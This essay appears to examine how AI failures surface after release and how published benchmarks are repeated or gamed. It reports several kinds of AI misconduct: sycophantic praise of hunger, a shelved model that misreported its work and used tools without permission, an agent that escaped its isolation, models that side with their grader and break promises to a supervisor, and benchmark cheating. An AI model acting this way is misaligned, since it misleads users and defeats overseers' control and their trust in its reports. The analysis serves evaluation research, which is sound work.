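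The harm could still have been serious for some people. In one exchange that Bloomberg reported, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT to praise hunger, and it did. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reproduces part of the reply. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki of OpenAI's first post on the problem. If one in 10,000 of them asked about something that serious while the update was live, that would be 50,000 people, and restoring the old model wouldn't undo anything they had done on the updated model's advice.

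In that first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the post "relatively thin" but compared the later review to a good report on a computer outage. In the review, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations even for minor updates.

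Both sides of the argument can use this case. OpenAI admitted that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much even a year before. Only use could have revealed that. This reliance also counts against the view that society adapts gradually, because people started confiding in a chatbot without any organisation having to rebuild its work first. But the fault that users found had been foreseen. OpenAI's own rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, so they could have written the missing test before the release.

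### A model stopped before release

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse in two respects on tests of alignment, which is how well a model does what people want of it. It was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

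The improvement and one of the faults may be closely related. Jain said in a statement carried by the Associated Press (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when an agent meets a software bug, but dangerous when the obstacle is a missing permission.

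OpenAI's testing found a fault before the public had to, and the company gave up a release because of it. This is a clear example of what Hyatt's admirers credit his book with achieving. The decision is more credible because it went against the company's immediate commercial interest. It is much harder to say how dangerous the model was, because OpenAI seems to have published its conclusion without the measurements.

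Outsiders had much less information about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, than about the released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's tests and safeguards, has over twenty pages on alignment alone. They include tests for deception in coding and with a broken search tool, and evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. For GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders had mainly Jain's statements. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) quotes Fazl Barez of Oxford, who noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

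Outsiders also need the missing figures to judge the next model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks later. According to the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. Dishonest reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the shelved model's scores, outsiders can't tell how much its successor improved or what results OpenAI considers too poor for release.

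Other developers lose out too, because a detailed account of how GPT-6.1 Astra went wrong might help them avoid the same fault. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it.

### When learning from use is tolerable

A developer can reasonably leave a fault for users to find if the harm is small and reversible and the developer will notice it quickly. Kinds of failure differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

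| Failure | Worst likely harm | Reversible? | Time to notice | Is learning from use tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritating tone | Wasted time | Yes | Days | Yes |
| Flattery | Severe for a few users | Not always | Days for the general pattern | Only after specific tests and a small trial |
| Agent exceeding its permissions | Lost files, leaked data, harm to third parties | Files perhaps, leaks no | Minutes to months | Only with restricted access and close monitoring |
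| Help with a biological weapon | Mass death | No | Perhaps only after an attack | No |
| Loss of human control | Possibly human extinction | No | Perhaps too late | No |

Developers can also detect a fault well before they stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No developer can do this with a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download, because it cannot recall the copies.

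The two faults of GPT-6.1 Astra were worse together than either would have been alone. If an agent exceeds its permissions but reports honestly, its user has a chance to repair the damage and warn the developer. If it also misreports what it did, the user may not find out for months. Developers therefore have good reason to stop a release over dishonest reporting, even when each lie looks trivial.

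Nobody can place an unknown fault in the table before it appears, but a developer knows before release what a system will be able to access. Learning from a model's mistakes after release is safer when the model can only draft text for a person to read than when the same model has the password to a hospital's records.

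## Can outsiders repeat published AI tests?

Outsiders can repeat some published AI tests by typing a single command, but other tests depend on tasks, software or models that they can't get. A builder who wanted to repeat Hyatt's fire test lacked only the special cement, while someone repeating an AI test may lack several things. Even with everything they need, they shouldn't expect exactly the same score, because AI models choose their words partly at random.

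### From task to score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is one of the more open benchmarks in use in late 2026. It tests agents on work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Stanford University, the Laude Institute and outside contributors develop it. Many of the tasks go beyond ordinary programming. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) lists the previous version's tasks, which involve medical claims, a heat-pump warranty, a freight schedule and a mathematical proof, among other subjects.

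Each task consists of a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer environment with the files and programs the task needs), a set of automatic checks, and a worked solution. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes these four parts for an earlier version.

Contributors propose Terminal-Bench's tasks, and experts review them with help from AI programs, so the tasks are not a random sample of real work. The developers also run the worked solution to make sure the checks accept a right answer, and have an agent try to cheat to see whether the checks accept a wrong one. For version 4.0 they repaired 19 tasks and removed 8 of the previous 74, including two that all the latest models solved on every attempt. Removing easy tasks helps to tell strong models apart, but it also means that an agent that scores 65 per cent can't necessarily do 65 per cent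 of the work people do in terminals.

A run goes like this:

1. The harness starts the container and gives the model the instruction and the time limit, which is now eight hours for every task.
2. The model writes a command, an agent program carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next one. The agent can use the internet, though the instructions tell it not to look for solutions there.
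3. When the agent stops, the harness copies its finished files into a second container and runs the checks there. The agent never has access to that container, so it can't tamper with the checks.
4. The attempt passes or fails. The harness makes five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, and the score is the share of the 330 attempts that pass.

The five attempts matter because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. In one public record on Harbor Hub, where testers store their results, GPT-5.5 solved a task from an earlier version in all five attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved it three times, and also ran out of time on three attempts.

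An outsider can run Terminal-Bench with a one-line command from its instructions, which specifies the benchmark version, the cloud service that supplies the computers, the agent program, the model and the number of attempts. Settings that the command leaves out can still affect the result. The developers ran Sonnet 5 without an optional setting that allows longer outputs, and acknowledged that the setting might have helped because Sonnet 5 struggled to stay within its output limit.

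### What a system card discloses

A system card usually gives only a score and a few lines of settings. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised on a web page called *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, has one of the fuller accounts. Anthropic reported a score of 82 per cent from five attempts at each of 89 tasks. It named the agent program and gave the processor and memory limits, the time limits and the model's reasoning effort. It allowed a million tokens (words or parts of words) per task. An outsider with access to the model would have a good chance of repeating that test.

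Disclosure can also show that a score measures more than the named model. R&D World (2026) reports that Anthropic scored its model Fable 5 at 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On 20.9 per cent of the attempts, however, Fable 5's safeguards blocked the task and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. The score therefore measures the two models together with the rule for switching between them. If Anthropic later adjusted the safeguards, an outsider could get a different score from the same Fable 5.

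In the talk *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation*, Chlebus (2026) looked at seven model releases that each reported between 15 and 82 benchmarks, and found that developers rarely share the prompts, harnesses, scoring rules and model settings behind such results. The talk also promoted a tool for solving this problem, so Chlebus had some reason to stress it.

Some of the omissions are deliberate and sensible. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends openness by default, except for test questions about weapons and for methods of getting around a model's safeguards. For those, it suggests that testers publish how they built and validated the test, perhaps with harmless invented examples. Readers can then judge whether the design makes sense, but only people with special permission can repeat the test.

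### Rerunning, rebuilding and checking another way

An outsider can run the original code on the same model, build a new version of the test from its description, or check the developer's conclusion with a different test. The three approaches need different materials, and success means something different for each.

| Method | What the outsider needs | What often prevents it | What agreement would show |
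|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | The tasks, the harness and the same model | Private tasks, undisclosed settings, a changed or withdrawn model | The score was not a lucky run or a reporting mistake |
| Rebuild the test | A detailed description and the same model | Missing details | The score does not depend on a quirk in the original code |
| Use a different test | A clear claim and access to the model | No suitable second test, or no access to the model | The conclusion holds beyond one set of tasks |

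Rerunning a published test is the easiest kind of repetition to interpret, provided that both sides use the same version of everything. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and the score of one combination of model and agent program improved by 12.1 per cent, although the model hadn't changed. The developers now number their versions to show whether older results still hold. If the first number changes, testers have to run the agents again. If only the second changes, they can regrade the files the agents have already produced. If only the third changes, the old scores stand. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1 with the same 66 tasks and updated checks, so moving from 4.0 to 4.1 requires no new runs. Shaw asks developers to state the exact version in their reports.

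A university can afford one complete run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which cost between $134 and $2,059 for the leading entries on its leaderboard. Trying twenty combinations of settings to find the one the developer used would cost twenty times as much. Longer tasks also require more computer time. Under the new limit, 330 attempts could take up to 2,640 hours, although a tester can run many of them at once.

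Private tasks are a harder obstacle, because outsiders may not be able to buy access to them at any price. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 private coding tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that reruns benchmarks independently, has its own implementation, so at least one outsider can check a developer's score, but its readers still can't inspect the questions. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a compromise, a US government programme in which researchers and developers can have models tested on data they never see. Every model gets the same hidden questions, but participants have to trust NIST to choose the questions and grade the answers well. The programme has begun with models that analyse images.

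Outsiders sometimes can't repeat a test because the model is unavailable. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days and never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't test either one now, even with a good published description of the original test.

Rebuilding a test from its description can reveal faults that a rerun would repeat. Anyone who had rerun Terminal-Bench 2.0 would have run the same 28 faulty tasks and probably got a similar score. A team that wrote its own instructions and checks from a description of the test probably wouldn't make all the same mistakes. But if the rebuilt test gave a different score, the team couldn't easily tell whether the original was wrong or the description left something out.

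A different test can be worth more than another repetition, as Slater's simple beams were after six misleading measurements of flat slabs.

Terminal-Bench gives a milder example. On version 2.1, Fable 5 scored 83.8 per cent, Grok 4.5 scored 79.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9. On version 3.0, which was much harder and covered more kinds of work, Fable 5 scored 33.8, Opus 4.8 scored 21.1 and Grok 4.5 scored 17.8. Fable 5 led on both versions, but Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 swapped places. Grok 4.5's lead of 0.4 points on version 2.1 had been weak evidence that it was the better of the two. The same people built both versions, so this is a weaker check than a test from an unrelated group.

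### How the harness changes the score

In an experiment that Anthropic described in February 2026, its engineers changed only the computing resources available to the agents. They ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different resource allowances, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that the most generous setup scored 6 percentage points higher than the tightest, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The leading models on a public ranking often differ by less.

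Up to about three times the amount specified for a task, the extra resources mainly prevented failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a container running out of memory at a busy moment. Beyond that, agents began to solve problems they had previously failed. An agent with plenty of memory can load a large library or try a brute-force solution that would crash a smaller machine.

Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. A tester who wants to know the best a model can do needs to give it ample resources, while a company with cheap computers needs to know how well it works on them. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose limits that no longer affected the scores. This removes much of the accidental variation, but the benchmark therefore measures performance under fairly generous conditions.

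The agent program also affects the score. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had at least four published scores on Terminal-Bench. One came from the testing company Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, and R&D World collected the others.

| Who ran the test | Version | Agent program | GPT-5.5's score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | 2.0 | Terminus 2 | 73.2 |
| Harbor leaderboard, as cited by Anthropic | 2.1 | mini-SWE-agent | about 81 |
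| Anthropic | 2.1 | mini-SWE-agent | 83 |
| OpenAI | 2.1 | OpenAI's own choice | 88.0 |

The 73.2 score is not directly comparable with the rest because version 2.1 fixed so many tasks. But the other three scores are for one model on one version, and they still differ by up to 7 points. R&D World notes that GPT-5.5's lead over Anthropic's models narrows or reverses when every model uses the same agent program. Each company had an interest in the setup it chose, though neither was necessarily dishonest. OpenAI, for example, presumably knows how to get good results from its own model.

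Testing every model with the same agent program makes it easier to compare the models themselves, while testing each model with its maker's program is closer to testing what customers will buy. Readers can use either kind of score if they know which it is.

### How much of a lead is noise?

Suppose a model answers 400 out of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80 per cent. The questions are a sample from a much larger number that the testers could have asked, and another 500 would have given a slightly different score. If the questions are independent of one another, the usual measure of this uncertainty, the standard error, is

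√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

where p is the score and n the number of questions. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 76.5 to 83.5. With fewer questions it is wider. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100, for which the interval is 74 to 89.

Suppose a second model scores 82 per cent on a separate set of 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Combining both models' errors gives the difference between their scores a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The second model's lead is only 2 points, so it could easily be noise.

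Two models usually answer the same questions, however, and a tester can take advantage of this with a paired comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is better. The evidence comes from the questions on which they disagree. If b is the number that only the leading model solves and c the number that only the other solves, the lead is (b − c) ÷ n and its standard error is

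√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

In each row of the next table, the models score 82 and 80 per cent on the same 500 questions.

| Only the leader solves | Only the other solves | Standard error of the lead (points) | 95 per cent interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 2.5 | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The top row shows roughly what would happen if the two models' successes were unrelated. In the bottom row the models agree on nearly everything, so the same 2-point lead is fairly good evidence of a real difference. An outsider who has only the two averages can't tell which row applies.

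Publishing the result for every question lets outsiders analyse a test independently, which is a strong reason to do it. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, the programmer simonw (2026) loaded Terminal-Bench's public results, covering 10,947 attempts by 27 combinations of agent and model, into a database and analysed them. A February 2026 NIST report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the performance of each AI model. The report tested this approach on answers from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

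The calculation so far covers only the error from the choice of questions. An agent's score also varies from run to run, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two agent programs. The score for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off. They concluded that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

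Averaging several runs reduces this error. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of five independent runs has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √5, or about 0.7. But repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only a small number of tasks. A thousand attempts at the same 66 tasks would give a very precise score for those tasks but hardly any more information about performance on others.

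This can make published margins confusing. The leading entry for Terminal-Bench 2.1 scored 83.8 per cent, plus or minus 1.2, from 445 attempts at 89 tasks. Even if every attempt had been at a different task, the standard error would have been 1.7 points. The published margin is smaller, so it must describe how much the score would vary if somebody reran the same 89 tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, the standard error would be between 1.7 and 3.9 points, depending on how often repeated attempts at a task had the same result.

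Rankings rarely reflect such doubts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1. Each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 points, so Kimi leads Gemini by little more than one task.

### Shared software and reporting rules

Shared software can remove many accidental differences between tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made its testing program, Inspect, public in May 2024, according to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Inspect lets a tester assemble an evaluation from separate parts. One part holds the questions, another controls how the model works on them and which tools it has, and a third grades the answers. To test a different model, the tester can change the model's name and leave the rest alone. Inspect also records what happened, so another person can read the individual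 answers as well as the score.

Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations, and its licence lets anyone use and change it. By 26 September 2026 it had reached version 0.3.271, still labelled a beta. Because it changes so often, testers need to report which version they used. Two groups can use Inspect to run the same test if both have the questions and access to the model, but Inspect can't supply private questions or access to a closed model.

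A developer that won't release its tests can at least describe them properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers how the testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's best performance, and how the results affected the developer's decisions. Publishing the questions from these tests could be dangerous, so a good description may be all most outsiders get.

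In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent model reports with STREAM. It noted that several developers already gave many details to selected organisations such as national institutes, and argued that wider disclosure would let more experts find mistakes. Developers sometimes test under severe time pressure before a release, which may well lead to mistakes. STREAM's latest revision, from September 2025, still covers only chemical and biological tests. It is voluntary, and a report can be complete even if the test was badly chosen.

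NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, applies to a wider range of subjects. The agency published a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time has the same average score as one that solves a different 80 each time, but only the first lets users predict which tasks it will solve.

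NIST seems not to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, though it had started asking for comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance that built on AI 800-2 and added more advice for independent testers.

Much of that advice concerns adjusting a test until the model performs well. A tester may have to rewrite a confusing prompt or allow more reasoning, and could choose settings that happen to suit those particular questions. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into groups. The tester explores with a handful, adjusts the settings on about 70 to 80 per cent, and calculates the published score only from the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. Scoring fewer questions increases the standard error. If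 only 100 of 500 questions are left for the final score, the standard error for a model that scores 80 per cent rises from 1.8 points to 4.

To catch faults in the tester's setup that make a model run badly, the International Network also suggests comparing the score from a trial run with the developer's published score and investigating any large difference. This is sensible, since the fault may well be the tester's, but it could also make outside tests less independent. If testers keep looking for mistakes when their score is too low and stop as soon as it matches the developer's, they are less likely to discover that the developer's score was too high. Testers could avoid this by deciding in advance which checks to make and reporting the scores they got before each correction.

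Governments have also begun to run tests together. The International Network's institutes held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third on AI agents. UK AISI lists eight countries and the European Commission among the participants, and says the aim is to agree on better methods. If several institutes run the same tasks on the same model and get different scores, they can compare their setups to find the cause, which an outsider can't do from two companies' system cards.

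The British and American institutes have used the same approach on a current model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) includes a test of whether the model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The results have 95 per cent confidence intervals, so readers can see how much of the difference between models might be chance.

Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported on 4 August that the US government had finished its framework for testing advanced models but had not disclosed the document or its measures. Without those details, outsiders can't repeat even a well-designed test.

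### Models that anyone can retest

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an outsider can keep a copy and test exactly the same model years later, even if the developer has shut down. In April 2026 the American institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. A university with enough computing power could run the same model.

An outsider testing a closed model sends questions to the developer's computers and gets answers back. The developer can retire the model, change its safeguards or adjust how it runs, and the outsider may not know. A model name with an exact date or version number helps, but doesn't guarantee that the safeguards and the way the model runs have stayed the same.

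Even with open weights, outsiders may not be able to repeat a published test. The International Network warns that testers who run a model themselves are particularly likely to run a degraded version by accident. They may store its numbers less precisely to save memory, or arrange the text in a format it wasn't trained on. All seven releases in Chlebus's talk were open-weight models, but outsiders still lacked the test details needed to reproduce their published scores.

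The models that are easiest to retest have also tended to be less capable. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 appeared in July 2026, the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 5.1 per cent and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4 per cent. Some of that gap may be due to the agent programs used, because GLM 5.2 ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. Outsiders can investigate this by downloading GLM 5.2 and running it in another agent program, but they can retest GPT-5.6 Sol only while OpenAI offers it.

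## Can developers or models game a published test?

Both developers and models can game a published test, and a score can also be too high unintentionally. An outsider could repeat such a test perfectly, get the same score and still draw the wrong conclusion.

A developer can game a test on purpose by training a model on the questions, or by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Both also happen without any intent to cheat, because test questions get into training data along with the rest of the web, and a developer with several candidate models has to pick one somehow.

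Intent is harder to establish with models, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut may have misread the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* therefore defines cheating as going outside the scope or rules of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. In the concrete trade, only people could game a test, for instance by choosing which arch to load in front of customers.

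### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Contamination can come from a benchmark's files on the web, or from a blog post that discusses its answers. If the benchmark uses public material, the answers may have been in the training data before the benchmark existed.

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of software repairs, could be gamed because the original fixes and their tests were on the web for anyone to copy. Each task begins with a report of a bug that a human programmer has since fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair. It passes if hidden tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks.

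In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the answers in training, and many of the tests were faulty.

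OpenAI first noticed the leak in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company thought were almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the answer and had 15 turns to draw out details from the other model. A judging model rated each reply for new details, and in the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, produced the fix down to the line numbers.

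Success with this method is good evidence of exposure, but failure doesn't rule exposure out, because a model may have learned something useful from the text without being able to recite it. The method also doesn't measure how much a leak has raised the score, although OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen before.

For the faulty tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

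- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow. Some insisted on a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug, while the tests checked for repairs to three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

The leaks and the faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply an unstated name that no programmer could be expected to guess without seeing the fix.

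The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the 500. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score had risen in six months. Leaks may not explain that whole rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks and a few solutions may have been lucky guesses. But a lead of a few points was still a poor reason to choose one model over another.

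OpenAI's account is fairly credible because the company helped create the benchmark and its own model was among those that had seen the answers. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. AI agents working under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

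Even by the lower count, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score only 72.6 per cent. The model that scored 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed some broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete repairs could explain part of this, but the agents found that fault in only 4.1 per cent of tasks. To pass the rest, the model must have guessed what the tests required or remembered it.

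Benchmark creators can make accidental leaks less likely by putting their files behind a password, or by adding a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find the files and filter them out of their training data. OpenAI recommends both. Neither would have protected SWE-bench, because the original fixes were on the web without a canary string.

### The luck of the best of 27

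Chatbot Arena is a public website that compares models without a fixed set of questions. Visitors type whatever they like, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models, then published a score only for the one they chose. They counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta in early 2025. Meta tested its versions just before releasing its Llama 4 models.

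Picking the best score overstates performance even if all 27 versions are equally good, because each score rests on a limited number of votes and so contains some error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed. Each version then has an 84.13 per cent chance of scoring less than one standard deviation above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.8413²⁷, or about 0.9 per cent, so the best score will almost certainly be more than one standard deviation too high. The chance that all 27 scores are less than two standard deviations too high is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54 per cent. On average, the best of the 27 is 2.0 standard deviations too high by luck alone.

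The number of points a developer can gain from private tests depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice without telling the operators, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about plus or minus 21 points, imply a standard deviation of about 11. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of only about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.

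| Equally good versions tested | Average luck of the best (standard deviations) | Points, if one standard deviation is 5 | Points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues also published much larger figures from a simulation. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, which seems fair. The scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for luck alone to produce a 100-point gain from 10 versions.

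LMArena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can test many versions and keep the best result can raise its score through noise alone. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply had not addressed this point.

LMArena's better answer is that people keep voting after a model's release. If the site pools old and new votes, a lucky 10-point gain from 3,000 early votes shrinks to 6 points after another 2,000 votes, and continues to shrink toward zero. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Leaving the early votes out of the published score would remove the lucky gain immediately.

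New votes won't correct for selection among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may be luck, but the higher-scoring version may also be better, or at least preferred by the site's visitors. LMArena sees letting developers test several versions as a service to them, and says that any developer may test as many as the site can handle. Singh and colleagues, however, found no private tests by academic laboratories.

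Developers can also practise for a test without seeing its questions. When Singh and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of data from the Arena, the models' win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human voters. Both sides had a stake in the result, since LMArena runs the Arena and several of Singh's colleagues work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

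### Models that work for the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's behavior. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell by watching the model which it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They changed what the model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too:

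1. They had a language model write thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In these, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that it had learned the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader over the users.

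They repeated this with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and with European Union law as a control. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it usually identified that party.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, though the trend was clear on some sets and mixed on others. The results changed much less when the documents described conflicts among users, leadership and European law, so the later versions had not simply become more likely to act on anything they learned from the documents.

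In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent after learning that it rewarded honesty. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when finishing was rewarded and 9 per cent when honesty was.

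The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. But when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word. This is a problem for published honesty tests, because a model like this could pass one by working out that it rewards honesty.

The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI's released models also receive safety training. The added documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked, and the method took many adjustments to work. The results are good evidence that this run made the model more attentive to its grader, but much weaker evidence of how strong the effect is in a finished product.

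### Points for work not done

The evaluation group METR ran into a plainer problem, cheating, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

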